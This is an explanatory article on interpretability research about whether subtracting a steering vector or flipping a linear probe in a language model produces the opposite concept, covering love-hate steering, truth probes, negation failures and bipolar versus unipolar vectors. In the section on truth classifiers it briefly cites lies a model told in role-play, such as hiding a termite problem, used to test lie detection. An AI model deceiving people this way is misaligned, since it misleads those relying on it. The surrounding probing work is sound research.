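# Whether negating a probe or steering direction yields the opposite concept

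## What does it mean to negate a direction in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have found that many concepts, including happiness, French and the refusal to answer a request, correspond to particular directions in the space of those numbers. Adding the happiness direction to these numbers makes the text happier. Subtracting it may sometimes make the text sadder, but it could also make the text emotionally neutral, change its subject, leave it unchanged or make it incoherent. "Negating a direction" can also mean several different operations, and not every concept has an opposite.

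### Activations and directions

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the last vector in the stream. An activation is one token's vector at one layer. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 48 layers, and each of its activations has 1,600 numbers.

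Such an activation is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than today's models. Adding and subtracting vectors from word2vec, an early set of word vectors, solves some analogies, and in certain image generators, shifting along one direction makes a face smile. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version for language models, in which the direction for a contrast such as love versus hate stays roughly the same across a wide range of inputs.

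To find a direction, researchers usually run two sets of texts through the model, one that shows the concept and one for comparison, and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then subtract the comparison set's mean activation from the concept set's, which gives a difference-of-means vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still builds its vectors this way, including one for German and one for refusal. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) uses a variant that subtracts an overall mean of the model's activations instead of the comparison set's mean.

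A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation x as w·x + b, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant. It predicts that the concept is present when the score is positive. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, and the learned weights w are a direction.

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, using the formula h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering coefficient, which sets the strength of the change. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) scales v to length 1 and sets α to a multiple of the average length of the activations on its negative examples, which keeps the change in proportion to the activations.

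Ablation sets the component of the activation h along the direction v to zero: h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u is v scaled to length 1.

An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum can extract information about the concept, but not that this information affects the text. Successful steering does show an effect on the text. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. For example, *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes vectors that align with examples of a concept but suppress the concept when added.

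### Three operations under one name

The mildest form of negation is reversing a probe's output, so that activations it classified as "happy" are now classified as "not happy". This changes neither the model's activations nor its text. Reversing every classification requires flipping the sign of the constant b as well as the weights. Steering with a negative coefficient changes the model's activations by moving them all the same distance backwards along v. Ablation removes each activation's component along v, which may be large or close to zero.

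Suppose that v has length 1 and that two activations have components of 3 and 0.5 along it. Steering with α = −3 changes these components to 0 and −2.5, while ablation changes both to 0. Steering therefore pushes the second activation far past zero, which ablation never does. Reversing the sign of v also makes no difference to ablation, because removing the component along v and removing the component along −v are the same calculation. Of these operations, steering with a negative coefficient is the most likely to turn happy text into sad text, if any of them can.

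In a real model, unlike in this example, the zero vector is generally not the neutral point, where an activation contains no happiness. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) points out that the mean activation at any layer of a transformer (the type of network behind these models) is far from zero. The post averages GPT-2-XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and looks up which tokens each average most resembles. Seven of the top eight are the same for all three, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". The genres appear only after the model's overall mean is subtracted, with "Elven" at the top of one list and "cosmic" at the top of another. ojorgensen calls this evidence anecdotal. An amount of happiness has to be measured from some reference activation, and the zero vector is a poor default,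 so setting a component to zero may produce an unusual activation rather than a neutral one.

### "Not hot" and "cold"

English uses "opposite" for two relations that logicians have distinguished since Aristotle. Two statements are contradictories when exactly one of them must be true, as with "the soup is hot" and "the soup is not hot." Contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false. "The soup is hot" and "the soup is cold" are contraries because the soup may be lukewarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dog, which cannot be both black and white but may be neither. "Not hot" means only that heat is absent, while "cold" describes a specific opposite state.

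For some concepts, "not X" and "the opposite of X" mean the same thing. *aristotle on opposites 2 contraries* (2008), a commentary on Aristotle's treatment of opposites, gives the example of odd and even numbers. "Not odd" and "even" pick out the same numbers because nothing lies between odd and even. Grammatical number in English works much the same way, because a countable noun that is not singular is plural. But "not happy" does not mean "sad", since an object such as a tax form is neither.

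Other concepts have no contrary. Aristotle held in *Categories* that an individual man or animal has no contrary, and neither does a species or genus. Cats and dogs are different animals, not opposites. Languages have no opposites either. A text that is not in French may be in German or Swahili, and neither language is more the opposite of French than the other.

A model can be steered towards a concept that has no opposite. Turner and colleagues made a wedding vector for GPT-2-XL from the word "weddings" minus a blank space. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. On a large sample of web text, the tokens whose probability the vector raised most were mostly about weddings, while those it lowered most had no obvious theme and changed by much less. This is roughly what one would expect if weddings have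 no particular opposite, though this test did not subtract the vector.

Aristotle also held that only statements, not single terms, can be contradictories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A probe's output amounts to a statement about an activation ("this one is happy"), and reversing the output gives its contradictory. A steering vector isn't a statement, so it has no contradictory. Reversing its sign pushes activations the other way along a line, but logic doesn't determine what the model will then write.

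### Five things that could happen

vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* describes an early happiness vector from an October 2023 paper by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere. Adding that vector made a model act giddy. Suppose we instead subtract a happiness vector while a model continues the sentence "My sister rang this morning to say", which it would ordinarily have finished with "she got the job, and I have been grinning ever since". The continuations in the table are invented to illustrate each outcome.

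| Outcome | A continuation after subtracting happiness |
|---|---|
| Absence | "she got the job. She starts on Monday and will take the early train." |
| Opposite | "she didn't get the job. Neither of us could stop crying." |
| Unrelated concept | "the parties shall, pursuant to section 4, convene on Monday." |
| No change | "she got the job, and we are all so thrilled for her." |
| Damage | "she she the job of the of morning the the" |

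In the "unrelated concept" row, the vector produces fluent legal prose, which is related to neither sadness nor joy. A test that only checks whether the happiness is gone would count this as a success. Garbled text would also pass, which is why steering experiments usually report fluency alongside the concept score.

Testing whether subtracting a happiness vector removes happiness requires a prompt that the model would normally continue happily. If the prompt is the opening of a tax form, the model writes flat prose with or without the subtraction, so the output won't show whether the subtraction removed anything. The scale used to rate the output also needs a neutral midpoint to distinguish the absence of happiness from its opposite, because a classifier with only two labels must label flat prose as happy or sad.

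Subtracting the same vector can have different effects depending on the coefficient, so any description of the effect is incomplete without it. A small coefficient may change nothing, while a larger one flattens the text and a large enough one can make it incoherent. Large positive coefficients can also damage the text. Turner and colleagues list a failed case in which a wedding vector with a coefficient of +100 made GPT-2-XL write broken sentences, though they were still about weddings.

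### Love minus Hate

Much of the expectation that reversing a vector reverses its concept comes from one example. To make GPT-2-XL write more lovingly, Turner and colleagues ran the model on the word "Love" and again on the word "Hate", then subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations for a new prompt, a method they called Activation Addition. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult. With the vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The demonstrations were selected, and for the main set of examples the paper shows the most compelling of three attempts. Still, they were striking, and the method needed only two words and no training.

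Negating the steering vector Love − Hate gives Hate − Love, the same vector one would get by swapping the two words. But adding Hate − Love may not make the text hateful, even if adding Love − Hate makes it loving. The layers above the one being steered are nonlinear, so equal and opposite changes at that layer need not produce equal and opposite changes in the text.

Results on film reviews gave the expectation some support. The model had to continue a review with the opposite sentiment, and the researchers counted how often a classifier labelled the sentiment as changed. They list only the love-hate vector for this test, so they presumably reversed its sign to shift reviews towards negative sentiment. The last row below comes from a version of *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) revised for a 2025 machine-learning conference.

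| Model | Positive to negative, unsteered → steered | Negative to positive, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 17.5% → 43.2% | 44.5% → 56.4% |
| LLaMA-3 | 13.8% → 26.8% | 41.7% → 66.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.7% → 39.5% | 20.0% → 34.9% |

Steering shifted sentiment in both directions in all three models, but not by equal amounts. OPT moved further towards negative reviews and LLaMA-3 further towards positive ones, and the two gains were close only in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The revised version used a different classifier, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others. Steering also made the text less fluent. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the disfluency score (lower is better) rose from about 17 or 18 to 29 in both directions. The revised version dropped the earlier claim to state-of-the-art results.

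Even this favorable case blurs the distinction between a concept's contrary and its absence. Turner and colleagues describe the subtracted prompt as the opposite of the desired property, "e.g. hate or indifference". Hate is a contrary of love, while indifference is closer to its absence, and vectors made with the two need not behave alike. Pairing love with a contrasting prompt seems to matter, since the paper's list of failures includes a vector made from "Love" minus a blank space, which left the model as insulting as before. ojorgensen suggests that this may be because love and hate are separate features with their own directions, so that Love − Hate both adds love and removes hate. Reversing the vector would then add hate and remove love, making the text hateful, as symmetry predicts, even if no single axis runs from love to hate.

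Before turning to language models, Turner and others found evidence against symmetry in a much smaller network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. *Maze-solving agents* (Turner, 2023) describes two vectors for this network. The cheese vector is the network's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations without. Subtracting it made the mouse largely ignore the cheese, but adding it did not increase cheese-seeking. The top-right vector, made by comparing a maze that has a path to the top-right corner with one that lacks it, showed the reverse pattern. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it had little effect. Turner did not know why. A reader commenting on the post proposed that the top-right vector changes the network's representation of the maze rather than its goals. Adding the vector would then signal a path that isn't there, while subtracting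 it in a maze without such a path would have little effect because there is no path signal to remove. The asymmetry also varied between networks. In a sister network trained on slightly different mazes, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in the one maze Turner reports.

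## Does flipping a probe's sign turn it into a detector of the opposite?

A correctly flipped probe detects whatever was labeled as lacking the concept in its training data. This is the opposite of the concept only if all the negative examples showed the opposite. Flipping a probe correctly requires changing the sign of both w and b in its score, w·x + b.

### The offset

Suppose w has length 1, and w·x averages 4 for examples without a concept X and 6 for examples with it. The natural boundary is the midpoint, 5, so b is −5 and the score is w·x − 5. An activation with w·x = 4.5 has a positive component along w, but its score is −0.5, so the probe classifies it as not-X. The table compares this probe with two ways of flipping it.

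| Component along w | Original probe | Both w and b flipped | Only w flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | +1 | −9 |
| 4.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −9.5 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | −11 |

Flipping the signs of both w and the bias reverses the sign of every score and leaves the boundary at 5, so everything that counted as X now counts as not-X, and vice versa. Flipping w alone moves the boundary to −5. The new probe would fire only on activations below −5, and nothing in the data comes close to that. A researcher who made this mistake might conclude that the opposite of X never occurs in the texts, when the real problem is the misplaced boundary.

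If b is zero, flipping w alone is enough. Some researchers arrange this by first subtracting the average training activation from every activation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) train their probes this way, with no b, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In the example, with equal numbers of both kinds of text, the average is 5, so the activation at 4.5 becomes −0.5. The offset is now in the average, so applying the flipped weights to raw activations brings the problem back. The average is also halfway between the two groups only if they are equally large. If nine in ten training examples lacked X, the average would be 4.2, and a probe with its boundary there would count the activation at 4.5 as X. The choice of reference point also matters for steering.

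AUROC, a common measure of probe quality, does not measure whether a probe's boundary is in the right place. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order. Because only the order of the scores matters, the bias b has no effect, and a probe with an excellent AUROC can still have a useless boundary. Flipping the weight vector w reverses the order, which turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

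Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested probes for whether a text breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. They found that a direction transferred to new domains with some loss in performance, but the threshold had to be reset for each domain. When they calibrated a direction on several collections of text and tested it on one they had left out, the mean AUROC was 0.728, against 0.849 when they calibrated and tested on the same collection. A threshold carried over from other domains, and meant to catch 95% of the positives, gave false-positive rates between 77% and 94%. Their score rises with compliance, while the detectors they compare it with use the opposite convention, so they also added a check for silently inverted results.

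### What a very negative score means

A score of −9 is not necessarily stronger evidence of the opposite than a score of −1, because the score measures only how easily a text can be told apart from the positive examples. Suppose that X is happiness and that half of the negative examples are tax forms, averaging 3.5 along w, while the other half are sad letters, averaging 4.5. Together they average 4, as before. The tax forms score −1.5 on average and the sad letters −0.5, so the probe places the tax forms further from happiness even though they aren't sadder. This could easily happen, since sad letters share a good deal of emotional vocabulary with happy ones.

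Training does not rank the negative examples against each other. A logistic probe's loss on a negative example falls as the probe's score for that example falls, whether the example is a tax form or a sad letter, and no term in the loss compares the two. The difference-of-means method averages all the negative examples together before computing the direction. A scale from sad through neutral to happy would require graded labels, or at least separate tests on sad and neutral texts.

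The score isn't a reliable measure of confidence either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that mapping it to the range from 0 to 1 does not make it a calibrated probability. A result of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe separates the classes badly. The score also depends on the activation's length, because doubling an activation doubles its component along w. This was not a serious problem for Sadhu and colleagues, who got about the same results after dividing out the length.

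If we are wrong about what a probe detects, we will also be wrong about what its flipped version detects. Sadhu and colleagues' probe was just as accurate when they deleted the rule from a case or replaced it with a different one. It was picking up general signs of wrongdoing rather than comparing the case with the rule. Flipping it would therefore detect the absence of those signs, not compliance with the rule.

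Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate a related problem with the example of someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the reverse. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them or trade on them. A probe can likewise produce correct answers by reversing a signal that the model uses differently. Adding the probe's direction to the activations may then have the opposite of the expected effect.

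### An axis with unlabelled ends

Truth should be the easiest case for a flipped probe. A plain factual statement that isn't true is false, so "not true" and "the opposite of true" mean the same thing. A reliable truth probe might also reveal when a model produces a statement that it internally represents as false. The early work on truth probes, from 2022 to 2024, is now mostly of historical interest, but it showed two different ways the sign can be wrong.

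Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction without any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and answers it both ways, which gives two statements, one true and one false. It records the activations for both and subtracts the average "yes" activation from the "yes" statements and the average "no" activation from the "no" statements, so that the answer word itself is less of a clue. It then trains a probe that turns each activation into a probability of truth, p⁺ for the "yes" statement and p⁻ for the "no" statement, by minimising

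[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which rules out the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to everything.

Flipping the signs of the probe's weights and offset turns every probability p into 1 − p. This leaves the first term of the loss unchanged, and the second too whenever the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives high scores to true statements and one that gives high scores to false statements are therefore equally good solutions, and training may produce either.

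Burns and colleagues dealt with this by computing accuracy under both labellings of the test set and reporting the higher one. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it means that accuracy cannot fall below 50%, and a probe that is right 40% of the time counts as 60% accurate. They also describe a way to tell which end is true and which is false without labels. If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The end where the "and" statement lands is the false end. This works only if the model represents such compound statements correctly.

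CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues put a series of wrong answers before the question. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

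Levinstein and Herrmann then tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model, using plain sentences paired with their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the model's last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation. This satisfies both terms of the loss almost perfectly, because exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation. Flipping the sign of such a probe gives a detector of the word "not".

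Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, because it removes the average difference between affirmative and negated sentences. But the figures come from a small neural network with a hidden layer, which can use other differences that a linear probe cannot. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes across the variants they tried. They also doubt that better normalisation would solve the underlying problem, because many properties besides truth obey the same rule. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss equally well.

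### The word "not"

Training on labelled data fixes which end of a probe's direction means "true", at least for sentences like those in the training set. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on labelled statements, nearly all of them affirmative, about topics such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were small neural networks, following an earlier design by Azaria and Mitchell. They were right 81% to 83% of the time on affirmative scientific facts, a topic left out of training. On negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), about half of which were true, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing every answer would have raised accuracy only to about 60%, so the probes had not simply swapped true and false. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy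 on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training sentences. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered a more specific explanation. They collected true and false statements on six topics, negated each by inserting "not", and recorded layer 12 activations in LLaMA3-8B. Two directions accounted for most of the difference between true and false statements. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for every sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative sentences but from true to false for negated ones. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

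They approximate the activation of a statement as

μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one.

The formula shows why a probe trained only on affirmative sentences has trouble with negated ones. Its true and false training examples differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe learns the direction t_G + t_P. True and false negated sentences differ by 2(t_G − t_P), and the gap between them along the learned direction is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still ranks true above false on negated sentences. If they are equally long, it cannot separate true from false, and if t_P is longer, it ranks them in reverse.

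Bürger and colleagues' classifier learns t_G from affirmative and negated statements together. The two kinds need slightly different offsets along t_G, so the classifier also learns a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements and uses it to adjust the boundary. They compared it with three other methods on topics left out of training and on lies the model told in role-play, such as when it played an estate agent hiding a termite problem.

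| Method | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on role-play lies |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

All of these methods learned from both affirmative and negated statements, and even the plain difference of means did well on new topics. The role-play results are less certain because they come from 104 replies, and the accuracies of logistic regression and CCS varied widely between training runs.

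### Negated statements in newer models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that weak models, rather than weak probes, caused the poor results on negated statements. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negated versions, repeating this for six topics and eight Llama models. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

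| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, though an AUROC just above 0.5 is barely better than chance. The kind of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence against Levinstein and Herrmann's view that the probing methods were to blame. They argue that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

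However, they examined only one layer per model, and the results depend heavily on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements. On negated ones, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked almost all the false statements above the true ones. Flipping the sign of these probes would correct their ranking of negated statements but reverse their ranking of affirmative ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both.

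The two directions from Bürger and colleagues account for the change. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. This fits the formula above, which predicts reversal while t_P is stronger, failure when the two are equal, and success once t_G is stronger. An early-layer probe may detect little more than whether the city and the country belong together, before the model has processed the "not".

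Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture of truth describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of its representation. Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 when they probed the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, so its failures on two topics may be partly due to the layer as well as the model. When Poulis and colleagues prompted the model to judge whether each statement was correct, the truth directions changed, and the probes sometimes generalized better to other factual tasks.

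### What else lies at the false end

A probe that correctly ranks true statements above false ones may still give low scores for reasons other than falsehood. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) computed one difference-of-means vector for true versus false statements and another for valid versus invalid arguments, in Qwen and Gemma models. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, adding or subtracting the vector for the property being judged reversed nearly all of the model's judgements. But the model had to choose between two labels, so when steering moved it away from "true", the only other answer available was "false".

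The truth and validity vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Vectors for two other yes-or-no judgements, about harmlessness and word categories, were nearly unrelated to the validity vector. The truth and validity vectors could also each change the models' judgements of the other property. In these models, the negated truth vector therefore partly represents "invalid" as well as "false". Qwen2.5-32B also confused truth with validity in its ordinary answers. Without step-by-step reasoning, it recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false one.

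Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested truth probes on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for classifying as true or false. They used sixteen models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often put these statements confidently in one class or the other rather than near the boundary, even with an added procedure that could return "neither" for uncertain cases.

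Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained separate probes for true, false and neither, each against the other two classes. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, the "true" and "false" directions would have a cosine similarity of −1. They were less opposed than that, especially with the better-performing of two training methods. This is partly due to the design, because both probes are trained to exclude "neither" statements, so both directions point partly away from them. If the three classes were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5 even though a single line ran from false to true. The result therefore doesn't rule out a true–false axis for statements about familiar things. But flipping the "true" probe gives a detector of "false or neither", so a researcher who wants to find falsehoods needs a probe trained to separate them from both other classes.

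## Does the negative end depend on what the concept was compared with?

The negative end does depend on the comparison. A difference-of-means vector runs from the mean of the comparison examples to the mean of the concept examples, so its reverse points back towards the comparison examples. For example, reversing a vector computed from happy and sad texts gives a direction from happiness to sadness. If the comparison texts are tax forms instead, the reversed vector points from happiness to tax forms, because no sad texts were used to compute it.

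Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, illustrate the choice with film reviews. Comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" sets one evaluation against the opposite one, which makes the contrast bipolar. Comparing it with "This film lasts two hours" sets an evaluation against the absence of one, which makes it unipolar. If μ₊, μ₋ and μ₀ are the mean activations on positive, negative and neutral texts, the two vectors are

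bipolar: μ₊ − μ₋

unipolar: μ₊ − μ₀.

Researchers use both bipolar and unipolar vectors. The love-minus-hate vector is bipolar. Persona vectors are typically bipolar too, because they compare prompts that encourage a trait with prompts that discourage it. The wedding vector, which subtracts a blank space, is roughly unipolar. A bipolar vector is the difference between two unipolar ones, since μ₊ − μ₋ = (μ₊ − μ₀) − (μ₋ − μ₀). It therefore contains information about negative texts that the unipolar vector μ₊ − μ₀ lacks.

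### Three means in a plane

A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Suppose the neutral mean is at (0, 0), the positive mean at (2, 0) and the negative mean at (−0.5, 2). The unipolar vector (positive minus neutral) is then (2, 0), and the bipolar vector (positive minus negative) is (2.5, −2).

| Starting point | Vector subtracted | Result | Distance from the negative mean |
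|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | (0, 0) | 2.06 |
| Neutral | Unipolar | (−2, 0) | 2.5 |
| Neutral | Half of bipolar | (−1.25, 1) | 1.25 |
| Positive | Unipolar | (0, 0) | 2.06 |
| Positive | Bipolar | (−0.5, 2) | 0 |

Subtracting the unipolar vector from the neutral mean gives a point further from the negative mean than the neutral mean was. A smaller coefficient barely helps, because even the closest point on this line, (−0.5, 0), is 2 away from the negative mean. Subtracting half of the bipolar vector gets much closer, though no multiple of it reaches the negative mean from the neutral mean. From the positive mean, subtracting the unipolar vector gives exactly the neutral mean and subtracting the bipolar vector gives exactly the negative mean, because those are the means the positive mean was compared with.

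The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.78, so they look like two versions of the same direction. A researcher who tried only adding them might well treat them as interchangeable.

For the reversed unipolar vector to get from the neutral mean to the negative one, some positive coefficient c must satisfy

μ₀ − c(μ₊ − μ₀) = μ₋.

This is possible only if the three means lie on one line, with neutral between the other two. Love, hate and indifference may well fail this condition. Love and hate are both strong emotions, so a vector from indifference to love probably includes some emotional intensity. Subtracting it from a neutral text would then reduce that intensity, which hateful text needs.

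Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and moving them close to the mean for some negative texts does not guarantee that the model will write negative text. But if subtracting the direction doesn't move activations towards the negative examples, there is little reason to expect it to produce the opposite concept.

### Concepts defined by pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, formalized the bipolar case. They define a binary concept through counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept. For gender, they use "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". If the model represents gender linearly, the differences between the paired words' vectors should be roughly parallel. Gender should also be detectable with a linear probe, and adding a vector to the activation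 for "He is the" should shift the model's next-word prediction from "king" towards "queen".

In this account, negating a vector just swaps the ends of the pair, as it does with Love − Hate. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives the example of English and Spanish, with pairs such as "good" and "bueno". Reversing the English-to-Spanish vector gives the Spanish-to-English vector.

The arithmetic also works for the model's predictions, as long as the vector is added after the last layer. There, the model compares its final activation h with a vector γ for each possible next token, and the log-odds of two tokens are

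log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Adding αv to h changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by αv · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), and subtracting αv changes them by the opposite amount. This determines only the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so a large step in either direction could make a third word more likely than both. Most steering also happens in earlier layers, where this symmetry need not hold.

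Reversing a vector should ideally leave other concepts alone. Park and colleagues replace the ordinary way of measuring angles with one they call the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. For example, gender and language can vary independently because a word can change from masculine to feminine in either English or French. Two vectors at right angles stay at right angles when one changes sign, so on this account subtracting a gender vector should affect language no more than adding it does. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a linear attribute, stating that moving along the attribute's direction must leave the probabilities of separable attributes unchanged.

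Languages have no opposites, so the effect of reversing a language vector depends on which two languages were contrasted. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) distinguishes a language concept, such as French, from a bilingual contrast, such as English to French. A vector from English to French and a vector from German to French both make text more French, but reversing the first moves text toward English, while reversing the second moves it toward German.

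The method needs suitable pairs of words, and many concepts don't have them. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives the example of truthfulness, which doesn't correspond to any particular pair of tokens. It also notes that a single pair can fit several concepts, so the reversed vector could change more than the researcher intended. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) mentions the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic researchers found in one of their models in 2024. A bridge has no obvious counterpart to complete a counterfactual pair.

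### Concepts without a natural opposite

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to concepts with no natural contrary, such as whether a word refers to an animal. Because being an animal has no natural contrary, the paper represents it as a vector with a definite length, whereas the earlier account used only a direction. Relative to a suitably chosen origin, animal words all have about the same positive component along this vector, and other words have a component of about zero.

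On this scale, zero already means "not an animal". Subtracting the vector once from something that has the feature removes it, and subtracting it again gives a negative amount, which no word has. The theory still predicts that doing this after the last layer makes animal words less likely, while all other words keep the same relative probabilities because their components along the vector are equal. The text would mention animals less without favoring any other subject. The theory makes no such prediction for earlier layers.

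In the theory, the contrast between two categories is the difference between their vectors. The vector from mammal to bird is the bird vector minus the mammal vector, and negating it gives the vector from bird to mammal. But a single linear direction can only encode a binary concept, as Park and colleagues noted in a 2024 workshop talk. Four categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile therefore need several directions, and the theory represents them as the corners of a tetrahedron. If the tetrahedron is regular, moving from the centre directly away from the mammal corner leads to the middle of the opposite face, which is equally far from bird, fish and reptile, so the reverse of "mammal" is an even mixture of the other three.

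Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3 models, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words and their relationships. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that this evidence is weak because the same right angles and shapes appear almost everywhere, including where, under the theory, they shouldn't. If so, finding them doesn't show that a model organises concepts as the theory describes. The objection has less force against the distinction between a contrast and a feature, because that distinction follows from the definitions.

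### Reversing the two kinds of vector

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tested both signs of a bipolar sentiment vector on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. They used a classifier to count how often steering made the model's response express the prompt's sentiment more strongly.

| Vector added | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
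| Positive − negative | 64% | 16% |
| Negative − positive | 21% | 72% |

The two rows are close to mirror images, as a bipolar vector should produce. However, the classifier's score was the probability of positive sentiment minus that of negative sentiment, and any decrease counted as a success on a negative prompt. Some of the 72% may be responses that became less cheerful without becoming negative. The paper calls this vector "unipolar" because it favours one pole, while the same group's later paper calls it "bipolar" because it compares two poles.

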